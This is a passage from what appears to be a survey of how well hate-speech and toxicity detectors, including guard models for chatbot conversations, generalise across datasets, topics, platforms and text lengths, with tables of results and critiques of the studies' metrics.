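The ready-made lists are not reliably better either. Both versions of HurtLex, another list, beat BERT on Civil Comments but lost to it on HateXplain. Schouten and colleagues examined a sample of errors on Civil Comments and found that BERT had missed an openly toxic word in about 32% of its errors, compared with 2% for the word list. The list made other errors, such as flagging "blame" because it contains "lame".

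Label definitions differ here too, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of keywords. HateXplain's annotators marked the words that justified their verdict on the post, while the other annotators marked the toxic words. Schouten and colleagues doubted the labels in 41% of the errors they sampled on HateXplain and 24% of those on Civil Comments. Marking words is also a different task from judging whole messages, where fine-tuned language models usually do better than older methods on unfamiliar data.

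### How researchers collect the texts

Toxic posts are rare, so researchers seldom label a purely random sample. HSOL's creators used biased sampling, searching Twitter for slurs and then adding other tweets by the users they found. Founta's creators used boosted random sampling. They drew a random sample, then used word lists and a measure of negative sentiment to increase its share of toxic tweets. Both teams used the same list of slurs, but 99% of HSOL's tweets contain a listed word, compared with only 32% of Founta's.

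Searching for slurs also changes the kind of toxicity in a dataset. In the classes that Yin and Zubiaga used, abuse makes up 7% of the toxic tweets in HSOL, 15% in Founta and 63% in AbusEval, whose tweets came from searches for milder phrases. Different definitions explain some of this difference, since HSOL and Founta count only hate speech as abuse. Yin and Zubiaga recommend search terms that are not offensive in themselves, except for detectors meant for communities that often use reclaimed slurs, because those detectors need many harmless examples of the words.

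Poor sampling can make a detector fail even on the test set of its own dataset. In an extreme case reported by Bourgeade and colleagues, T5 had a macro-F1 of only 0.39 on HatEval's test tweets about immigrants after training on HatEval's training tweets about immigrants, but 0.65 after training on Founta. The other four models showed the same pattern. Bourgeade and colleagues suspect that HatEval's training and test tweets differ a lot, although they come from the same platform and project.

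Collecting users' whole timelines can also fill a dataset with tweets by the same few people. A detector that learns their habits scores too high in-domain, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

### Topic and target

To isolate the effect of topic, researchers need texts from one platform, labelled under one set of rules. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz collected 20,000 English tweets on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports) for *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022). They found the tweets by searching for neutral words such as "church" and "referee", and one pool of 20 students labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or normal. The 100,000 tweets come from 85,396 users, so a detector could gain little by learning individual users' habits.

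They fine-tuned BERT on 18,000 tweets from one topic, tested it on 2,000 from each, and calculated how much of the home score it recovered:

recovery = score after training on another topic / score after training on the target topic.

Recovery averaged 96%, ranging from 89% (trained on politics, tested on gender) to 101% (trained on gender, tested on religion). The average score fell from about 0.82 to 0.78.

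The effect of changing topic may look small here because Toraman and colleagues used weighted F1. Only 7% of the English tweets are hateful, so if the F1 for hate speech fell from 0.50 to 0.25, the weighted score would drop by less than 0.02. Changing the dataset also appears to have little effect on this metric. A BERT model that other researchers had trained on HateXplain scored 0.77 on these tweets, or 94% of the 0.82 scored by BERT trained on the tweets themselves.

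The Turkish half of the study is more convincing. Toraman and colleagues built it the same way, but 28% of its tweets are hateful, so failures on hate speech show up more clearly in the metric. Average recovery was still 92%, and the worst result was 84%.

Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *DoDo Learning*, separated the topic of abuse from the gender of its target. They collected 7,000 tweets addressed to each of four groups (male and female footballers, and male and female members of the UK parliament) and had annotators label each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on two groups at a time. The table gives macro-F1 over the four classes.

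| Tested on | Trained on the same two groups | Trained on the other two groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 0.65 | 0.56 (politicians) | 0.09 |
| Politicians | 0.68 | 0.58 (footballers) | 0.11 |
| Men | 0.72 | 0.69 (women) | 0.03 |
| Women | 0.72 | 0.72 (men) | 0.00 |

Changing the target's gender barely lowers a detector's score, but changing the domain from football to politics lowers it by about 0.10. That is half of the usual gap between datasets, even though all the tweets come from the same platform and are labelled with the same four categories.

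The true effect of topic is probably somewhat smaller than 0.10, because the annotators also changed. Crowdworkers labelled the tweets to footballers, and a trained team labelled those to politicians after the crowdworkers had struggled with the task. Agreement between annotators was 0.50 for footballers and 0.67 for politicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Tweets to politicians are also longer, averaging 125 characters compared with 84. The results for men and women don't have this problem, because each of those training sets mixes both professions.

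### Training on several datasets

If detectors fail because each dataset covers only some topics and words, training on many datasets should help. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combined 13 datasets of English tweets and reduced their labels to hateful or not hateful. It compared three training sets for each base model: the single dataset that gave the best average result, a sample of the same size drawn from all the datasets, and all the datasets combined. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over 12 test sets. TimeLMs is a RoBERTa model further pretrained on tweets.

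| Base model | Best single dataset | Mixed sample of the same size | All 58,213 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BERTweet | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TimeLMs | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The full pool adds about 0.10 to the score. The mixed samples show that variety helps even without extra data, but Antypas and Camacho-Collados also balanced those samples between hateful and other tweets, which may explain some of the gain.

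A model that improves on unfamiliar datasets sometimes gets worse on one it was trained on. BERT scored 0.74 on a set of tweets about the 2020 US election after training on that set alone, but 0.61 after training on the whole pool of datasets. That test set has 59 hateful tweets, so the loss is uncertain. The other three models' scores on their best single dataset changed by between −0.02 and +0.01.

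These averages don't measure performance on unfamiliar data, because all 12 test sets come from datasets in the pool. A detector can do well on them by learning a separate rule for each dataset. For example, the pooled BERT may have learned to flag the topic in a set of tweets about East Asians during the pandemic. In that set, 97% of the test tweets count as hateful, and BERT scores 0.49, exactly what flagging every tweet would give.

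The only test on unfamiliar data used 171 new tweets, of which 20 were hateful. Detectors trained on the full pool scored between 0.51 and 0.64, while those trained on the small mixed samples scored between 0.61 and 0.78. More data apparently made the detectors worse, perhaps because the samples were balanced and the full pool was not. This is weak evidence, since the test had only 20 hateful tweets and one annotator.

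In a fairer test with their three classes, Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on two datasets and tested it on the third. Macro-F1 averaged 0.60, compared with 0.55 after training on one other dataset and 0.71 in-domain. Pooling closed about a third of the gap. It beat the best single training dataset for each test set by only 0.01, but developers can't identify that dataset without labels from the target. In GenOffense, leaving the test dataset out of a pool of eight removed the entire benefit of pooling.

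Pooling datasets can even make a detector worse when their label definitions conflict. Bourgeade and colleagues tested T5 on tweets from the Implicit Hate dataset, grouped by target. After training on two sets of tweets about racism and immigration, the model detected 63% of the hateful tweets about Muslims and 53% of those about immigrants or refugees. Adding four sets about misogyny and sexism lowered both figures to 42%, probably because racist tweets in the misogyny datasets are labelled as normal.

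A detector trained on all eight datasets had an average recall of 48%, weighted by group size, compared with 68% for one trained on Founta alone. The tests contain only hateful tweets, so they don't measure false alarms, which the Founta detector might raise more often.

Combining datasets works better when their definitions are similar. T5's macro-F1 on the misogyny dataset Evalita rose from 0.67 to 0.83 when Bourgeade and colleagues added other data about women. This may overstate the benefit, because one of the added datasets took most of its tweets about women from the same collections as Evalita.

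### Asking ten questions instead of one

*xList-Hate* (2026) is an attempt to deal with differences in label definitions directly. It separates what a text contains from the rule that decides whether such content counts as hate speech:

1. A large language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the text, each in a separate prompt. They ask, for example, whether it targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people, calls for exclusion, or only quotes hateful language.
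2. The answers form a list of ten zeros and ones.
3. A decision tree, trained on a labelled dataset, turns the list into a verdict. It might learn that one dataset requires a protected target while another doesn't.

A new definition requires only a new tree, which takes almost no computing power, and anyone can read the tree to see the rule. The main drawback is that each text requires ten model calls.

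The study compared the checklist with ordinary fine-tuning on eight language models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each detector was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four. One training set, Measuring Hate Speech, contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and another comes from the Stormfront forum. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the eight models.

| Trained on | Checklist, in-domain | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
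|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The checklist scores 0.06 to 0.14 lower than fine-tuning on the dataset used for training and, on average, no higher on unfamiliar datasets, where it won only 8 of 24 comparisons. The smallest Llama and a heavily compressed model with 8 billion parameters lower its average. Without those two, the checklist scores higher than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data after training on HateXplain (0.88 against 0.83) and Stormfront (0.85 against 0.84), but lower after training on Measuring Hate Speech (0.87 against 0.89). A checklist therefore seems most useful with a capable model and a narrow training set.

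*xList-Hate* draws a more favourable conclusion because it emphasises relative AUC, the score on another dataset as a percentage of the in-domain score. A detector can do well on this measure simply because its in-domain score is low. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the smallest Llama has a higher average relative AUC with the checklist (108%) than with fine-tuning (99%), but its actual AUC on unfamiliar datasets is lower with the checklist (0.68) than with fine-tuning (0.85).

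The results for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model show what a model learns from a dataset through fine-tuning but not through the checklist. The table gives AUROC on HateXplain's test posts.

| Trained on | Checklist | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Stormfront | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Training on HateXplain's own labels raises the checklist's score by only 0.02 to 0.04, but the fine-tuned model's by 0.08 to 0.19. The checklist uses only ten yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for learning a dataset's characteristic words. Some of the fine-tuned model's advantage on the dataset it was trained on probably comes from such words, though it may also have learned details of the label definition that the ten questions don't cover.

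The checklist has a clearer advantage over asking a model directly whether a text is hate speech. With Mistral, it raised AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by 0.08 to 0.18. The comparison isn't quite even, because the checklist's prompts include worked examples and its decision tree was trained on labelled data.

### Writing new training examples

Another way to widen a detector's experience is to generate texts about groups that existing datasets neglect. In HateXplain, the most frequent target group has 894 times as many examples as the least frequent. *PersonaHate* (2026) reduces this ratio to about 1.17 in four steps:

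1. GPT-4o infers descriptions of likely authors from hateful posts on 4chan. Ordinary personas from a public collection add variety.
2. An algorithm selects 2,285 personas that are as different from each other as possible.
3. Eight language models write short monologues in which each persona gives positive or negative views of each of 34 groups.
4. Six automatic judges label the 791,283 usable results, and a text counts as hateful if at least four judges agree. A roughly balanced selection of 67,452 texts becomes the training set.

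Training on this set improved performance on datasets from other sources. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 over four benchmarks rose from 0.71 to 0.78. A RoBERTa detector already trained on the adversarial examples from *Learning from the Worst* improved from 0.75 to 0.78.

Training a detector on pooled datasets works as well as training one on synthetic data. Antypas and Camacho-Collados released a model trained on their 13 datasets, and it averages 0.785 on the same four benchmarks, compared with 0.784 for Llama-3.1-8B after training on synthetic data. The comparison unfairly favours the pooled detector, because its training data included tweets from three of the benchmarks. But it also scores 0.83 on the fourth, a set of machine-written texts it had not seen.

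Two of the benchmarks favour the synthetic data. That fourth benchmark covers the same 34 groups and is also machine-written, so it resembles the synthetic training set more than it resembles most real platforms. The researchers also chose the four-judge rule by testing it on HateXplain, another of the benchmarks. Because language models wrote and labelled the texts, the detector learns to identify what those models label as hate speech. Their labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 87% of a sample.

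Language models can also label real text. In the 2026 experiments by Dang and colleagues, adding machine-labelled web texts to the training data raised multilingual BERT's average macro-F1 by nearly 0.04, more than continued pretraining did.

### Labelling a few texts from the new source

All these remedies try to do without labels from the place where the detector will run, but a small number of such labels may be more effective. Williams and colleagues further fine-tuned detectors trained on one of their four groups, using increasing numbers of tweets from another. In almost all cases, performance on the new group had clearly improved after 125 tweets, and it usually improved little further beyond 500. Performance on the original group generally didn't fall much and sometimes rose.

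Variety also mattered more than quantity in these experiments. Detectors trained on 3,000 tweets from one group had an average macro-F1 of 0.65 on the combined test set. Drawing the 3,000 tweets from all four groups instead raised this to 0.70, and increasing the number to 12,000 raised it only to 0.73. In the confusion matrices, a detector trained on 3,000 tweets to male footballers found 51% of the abusive tweets and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the others. A detector trained on the mixed set of the same size found 60% and wrongly flagged 2.8%.

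However, a random sample of 125 tweets would often not be enough. Williams and colleagues had enriched their training sets so that 16% to 34% of the tweets were abusive. Only 1.4% of randomly chosen tweets to female footballers are abusive, so 125 would contain about two abusive examples.

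## Do detectors trained on online comments work on conversations with AI systems?

Detectors trained on online comments work poorly on conversations with AI systems. In a 2023 study, a model trained on Jigsaw comments had an F1 of 0.28 on real chatbot prompts. The same model scored 0.72 when trained on such prompts. Guard models, which are trained on conversations, do much better, but some fail on conversations from an unfamiliar source.

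### How conversations differ from comments

People mostly post opinions on social media, but they ask a chatbot questions or give it instructions, so a harmful prompt can be polite. A detector trained on comments will tend to miss an invented prompt such as "Could you please help me write a letter that will frighten my neighbours into moving out?", which asks for help with intimidation but has no rude words. It will also tend to flag another invented prompt, "Why won't this stupid bloody code run?", which has rude words but a harmless aim.

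Many benchmarks merge toxic wording and harmful requests into a single "unsafe" label, although the two can overlap very little. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a guard model using the policy of the gaming platform Roblox, which has 25 categories, including spam, paid random items and directing users to other platforms. Of the 892 rule-breaking replies in their test set, only 169 (19%) fall under hate speech, threats and bullying, or profanity. A perfect detector of toxic language might miss most of the others.

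Policies also differ between products. Talk about dating may be fine in an app for adults and unacceptable in one for children, so the same text can need a different label in each.

The chatbot's answers need checking separately from the prompts, because a harmful prompt may get a harmless refusal. An answer can run to several paragraphs of headings and numbered steps without containing an insult. Nandwana and colleagues point out that older classifiers such as Perspective were not designed for text this long and complex.

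In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran four classifiers on the same chatbot replies. Two of them, Perspective and a RoBERTa detector, look for toxic language. The other two judge whether the chatbot carried out a harmful request or refused it. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four benchmarks, kappa was between 0.07 and 0.38 for two classifiers of the same kind, but never above 0.06 for two of different kinds. Kappa tends to be low when flags are rare, so these numbers exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the pattern suggests that detecting toxic wording and detecting compliance with harmful requests are nearly separate tasks.

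### ToxicChat

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Of these, 7.1% are labelled toxic. About a quarter of the toxic prompts are attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, often in harmless-looking words, so the toxic label in this dataset also covers both wording and intent.

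They first tested four existing detectors:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| HateBERT | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa, trained on tweets | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Three of the detectors miss most of the toxic prompts, while HateBERT flags most prompts, including harmless ones. If 7.1% of the test prompts are toxic, HateBERT's precision and recall imply that it flags 88% of the harmless prompts and only 77% of the toxic ones.

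Perspective's recall of 3% is partly due to its threshold. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated prompts with a Perspective score below 0.037 as harmless without reading them. This cleared 61% of the prompts in the first stage of labelling, and in a trial it missed only one of 48 toxic prompts. With a threshold of 0.037, Perspective would therefore have caught about 98% of the toxic prompts, but it would also have flagged roughly a third of the harmless ones, which is too many for most uses.

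This shortcut may also make the dataset too easy, because polite prompts with a harmful aim are the most likely to get a very low Perspective score and so go unread. However, Lin and colleagues did use GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts they had missed.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of several datasets and tested every version on ToxicChat, averaging the results over five seeds. The last column shows recall on the trick prompts.

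| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall, trick prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech tweets | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| ToxiGen | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentence openings from the web) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| ConvAbuse (chats with three older conversational agents) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
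| These five and a set of film reviews | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| ToxicChat | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

All the detectors were tested on the same prompts, so the prevalence of toxic prompts can't explain the differences between them. Apart from ToxicChat, the best training set is the one made of conversations, which suggests that domain matters. But ToxicChat's training half also shares its label definition with the test half, and nobody tuned thresholds for the other detectors. The difference of 0.44 between training on Jigsaw and training on ToxicChat therefore combines the effects of domain, label definition and threshold.

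Adding the chatbot's reply to the detector's input made almost no difference (0.73 instead of 0.72). Lin and colleagues had expected the reply to help, since a refusal is a clue that the prompt was harmful.

### Guard models on unfamiliar conversations

Guard models usually take a conversation and a list of prohibited categories as input, and generate a verdict, such as "unsafe", along with the category that applies.

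The largest recent test of how well detectors generalise uses GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built it from nine existing datasets. It covers 15 unsafe categories, from hate speech and self-harm to cyberattacks and AI agents that break a policy. People decided only 12,327 of the labels. For the other 20,133, the benchmark uses the label that three language models agreed on, although Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated.

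Mo and colleagues fine-tuned guard models on seven of the nine sources and held out ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. They also built RouteGuard, which sends each conversation to one or more of five small specialist models.

| Guard model | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
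| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| RouteGuard, 8B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On the held-out conversations, F1 falls by at least 0.24 for every model, while accuracy falls by at most 0.08. This is probably because a smaller share of these conversations is unsafe, and the published scores are enough to check. Accuracy gives the share of texts that a model gets wrong, and combining this with F1 gives the share that it correctly flags as unsafe. Comparing these shares across models shows that about 60% of the familiar test conversations are unsafe, but only 15% to 24% of the held-out ones.

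For Llama Guard 3, prevalence could explain the whole drop. With unchanged recall and false-positive rate, its F1 on the held-out sources would be between 0.60 and 0.77, and the measured score is 0.66. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall, however, fell from over 90% to between 23% and 35%, so it misses most unsafe conversations from the held-out sources. Models with nearly identical in-domain scores can therefore generalise very differently.

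RouteGuard is hardly better than Llama Guard 3 at separating safe from unsafe conversations, but it is better at assigning the right category. Its micro-F1 for this on the held-out sources is 0.53, compared with 0.46 for Llama Guard 3.

Without fine-tuning on GuardZoo, the released guard models look weak on the familiar sources. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.70, ShieldGemma-9B 0.76 and Qwen3Guard-8B 0.80. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 of about 0.75.

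Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their guard model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, compares a harmless reading of a prompt with a harmful one before classifying it. They trained it separately on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 for unsafe prompts, averaged over three seeds.

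| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ToxicChat | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The in-domain scores average 0.87 and the transfer scores 0.76, a gap of 0.11. Differences in prevalence largely cancel out, as they did with the four sets of tweets. The gap is about half the usual gap between sets of comments, although the comment studies mostly used macro-F1.

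An 8-billion-parameter guard model trained on either of two other safety datasets scores about 0.70 on ToxicChat, far above the 0.28 that RoBERTa scored in 2023 after training on Jigsaw comments. Some of that improvement must come from the model, which is many times larger than RoBERTa, and the newer test uses a later release of ToxicChat. But training on labels from the same source as the test still matters more than size. T5-large, a much smaller and older model, scores 0.82 after fine-tuning on ToxicChat.

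### Giving the model a written policy

A developer can put a product's rules in the prompt instead of collecting labels for every new product. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, most of which language models had helped to write. Each model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

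These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual rules, because a policy has about 21 rules on average and one wrong decision makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model that judged each rule with about 97% accuracy would get 54% of the policies exactly right, and one with 90% accuracy would get about 11%. A service that only needs to know whether a conversation breaks any rule would see fewer errors.

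Guard models can also struggle in the opposite direction, on social media posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts, including their images, according to the platform's policy. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it is based on, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so the exact scores are uncertain, and many of the platform's categories concern sexual or graphic images rather than toxic language.

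The loss is much smaller on hate speech alone. In *PersonaHate*, Llama Guard 3 averages an F1 of 0.74 on four benchmarks, 0.04 less than the RoBERTa detector that Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained on pooled tweets.

### Rewriting the same content for another field

Gugg and colleagues tried to change only the domain of a text. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts from four safety benchmarks to fit finance, chemical engineering, sports and social media, while keeping any harmful intent. Another language model rated how well the rewriting had preserved the harmful prompts, with average scores between 3.5 and 4.5 out of 5. Five chatbots from 2023 and 2024 then answered the original and rewritten prompts, and each benchmark's own classifier judged the answers.

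They report the results as odds ratios. If a classifier flags a share *p* of the answers, the odds of a flag are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the ratio is

odds before rewriting / odds after rewriting.

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio above 1 means fewer flags after rewriting. For example, Perspective flagged an average of 3.7% of the answers to toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and 0.8% after they were rewritten for finance. The odds are 0.039 and 0.008, so the ratio is about 4.7.

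| Benchmark | Statistically significant effects of rewriting |
|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | fewer flags in all four fields |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | fewer flags in all four fields |
| ToxiGen, hateful | fewer flags for finance |
| ToxiGen, neutral | fewer flags for finance and chemical engineering (both about 7.2) |
| HarmBench (harmful instructions) | fewer flags for social media (1.55) |
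| DoNotAnswer (harmful instructions) | slightly more flags for social media and sports |

Of the 24 combinations, 14 are significant, and 12 of those point to fewer flags. About one would be significant by chance.

Gugg and colleagues describe the ratios of 7.2 for neutral ToxiGen prompts as increases in flags, which contradicts their own definition. Their finance figures fit a decrease, from at most 0.3% of answers for any chatbot to none, so a large ratio here reflects a tiny change. They also describe HarmBench as stable in most fields, but in their finance figures, harmful answers fell from an average of 36% to 14%, a ratio of about 3.4.

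Gugg and colleagues conclude that specialist vocabulary makes the classifiers underestimate toxicity. This is plausible for Perspective, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the classifiers scored only the chatbots' answers and not the rewritten prompts. A prompt about bond trading may lead a chatbot to write a drier and less toxic answer. Human labels for a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

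The chatbot's task, as well as the vocabulary, affects how often its replies are flagged. When Gugg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to summarise hateful ToxiGen statements instead of answering them, the classifier flagged 29% of its replies, up from 1.5%. A faithful summary of a hateful statement repeats the hateful claim, and a detector that receives only the reply cannot distinguish a view the chatbot is reporting from one it is expressing.

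### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

A developer without a guard model has to either fine-tune a small encoder or prompt a large model. Atil and colleagues compared the two approaches on TRuST, their collection of social media posts and machine-written sentences, and found that fine-tuning had only a slightly higher F1 than the better of the prompted models. The test set has 982 texts, so an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

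The detectors differ more clearly in how often they flag harmless texts. The published precision and recall imply that fine-tuned RoBERTa flags 23% of the harmless texts as toxic, while GPT-4o and o4-mini both flag about 33%. Nearly half of the test texts are toxic, and false alarms lower F1 more when toxic texts are rarer. If only 10% were toxic, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.42 for RoBERTa and 0.37 for o4-mini. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, and it lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.77 to 0.72.

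TRuST also favours the encoders because they trained on texts from the same collection. When neither side has labels from the test source, prompted models usually come out level or ahead, as they did on the GenOffense benchmark. The November 2026 results in *PersonaHate* are the most recent comparison:

| Detector | Four hate-speech benchmarks | Six newer topics |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on 13 sets of tweets | 0.785 | 0.61 |
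| RoBERTa, trained on *Learning from the Worst* | 0.752 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.797 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 0.786 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.789 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 0.811 | – |

The newer topics include vaccines, masks and the riot at the US Capitol. Larger or more recent models are not reliably better on these topics, and Claude Opus 4.6 does worse than both encoders. A small amount of suitable training data matters more than the type of model. Fine-tuning on 540 synthetic examples about these topics raised the first RoBERTa detector's score from 0.61 to 0.73, above that of every prompted model in the test, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.61 to 0.77.

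Encoders are also much faster. DeBERTa-v3, which scored 0.775 on the four benchmarks after training on synthetic data, processed 520 texts a second on one graphics processor, about 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 processed through its online service.

Tests with written policies show the same near-tie. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter guard model scored an F1 of 88.2% on policies it received only at test time. Gemma-4-26B, a general model without any guard training, scored 88.8%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make a smaller model about as accurate as a larger general one, but not more accurate.

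Most tests of newer prompted models don't include a fine-tuned encoder for comparison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared eight prompted models on posts about AI, and GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.72. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5.6 only 0.41. None of these studies includes the strongest models of December 2026, so it is still unknown whether TRuST's narrow result for encoders holds with those models.

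In the most realistic comparison, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day. Only 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1, with a zero-shot prompt, found most of the hateful tweets but had very low precision. Perspective, the best of the trained detectors, did not achieve both high precision and high recall at any threshold. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that Perspective scored highest, so human moderators could start with those.

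## Does the length of a text change what a detector catches?

Detectors usually miss toxic language more often in long texts than in short ones, mainly because harmless text surrounds the toxic part. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of guard models, found that their recall on unsafe inputs fell by about 50 percentage points as the inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words. Length seems to matter much less within the normal range for online comments, although few studies have measured its effect there.

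### Text beyond the input limit

Most encoders can process only a limited number of tokens. BERT's limit is 512, including two special markers, which leaves 510 for the text. *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to handle longer texts: keeping only the beginning (truncation), splitting the text into pieces, or selecting the most relevant passages.

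Truncation can work well when the important information comes first, but an insult can appear anywhere in a text. Suppose a 2,000-token post contains one toxic sentence at a random position. A detector that processes only the first 510 tokens would miss about three quarters of such posts, even if it recognised every toxic sentence within those tokens.

Truncation affects no tweets and few comments. *CoGate-LSTM* (2025), which introduces a detector for Wikipedia comments, reports that 3.3% of them are longer than 500 tokens. Newer language models also accept much longer inputs, up to 8,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B and 32,000 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

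### Scoring a long text in pieces

Splitting a text avoids truncation, but the developer then has to combine the scores of the pieces. Suppose a detector gives one sentence a score of 0.95 and the other nineteen 0.05 each. The average is

(0.95 + 19 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.095,

which is below any usual threshold, although one sentence is almost certainly toxic.

Taking the maximum solves this problem, since the text then scores 0.95. But every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share *F* of clean pieces, and its errors are independent, it flags a clean text of *k* pieces with probability

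1 − (1 − *F*)^*k*.

With *F* = 2%, the detector would wrongly flag 10% of clean texts with 5 pieces, 33% with 20 and 87% with 100. Keeping the rate at 2% for texts with 20 pieces would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per piece. The real rates are probably lower, because pieces of the same text share a topic and an author, so their errors tend to occur together.

A developer could instead require at least two flagged pieces. This would lower the false-positive rate for a text of 20 pieces from 33% to 6%, but the detector would miss most texts that contain a single toxic sentence.

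Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured toxicity in 73,089 peer reviews of scientific papers. They split reviews of more than 510 tokens into 510-token windows and used the maximum score across windows as the review's score. Consecutive windows overlap by 254 tokens, so any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one window. A 1,500-token review gets about five windows, and so up to five times a short review's risk of a false alarm. They report that toxicity rose after 2017, apart from a dip in 2021. If reviews also became longer over those years, the scoring method would have raised the measured toxicity even if reviewers' language had not changed.

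In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score ten documents whole, in pieces of 2,000 characters and in pieces of 5,000. They then compared the whole-document scores with the averages for the pieces. The table shows the five documents longer than 5,000 characters.

| Length in characters | Whole document | Average of 2,000-character pieces | Average of 5,000-character pieces |
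|---|---|---|---|
| 6,964 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 7,053 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 9,644 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 9,820 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 9,917 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Averaging gives a higher score than scoring the whole text for all five documents, though the difference is sometimes tiny. It also changes their order. The longest document is the second least toxic when Perspective scores it whole, but the third least toxic by either average.

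One explanation is that harmless text dilutes the toxicity in a whole document. Another is that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each document, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe. If that limit already applied, the whole-document score would reflect only the opening, which may be milder than the rest.

These differences can change which documents a filter removes from pretraining data. With a threshold of 0.3, the strictest that Longpre and colleagues used, a filter would keep all ten documents if it scored them whole, but remove two if it averaged the scores of their 2,000-character pieces. Prabhumoye and colleagues split their corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each one separately.

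### Finding toxic sentences in a long list
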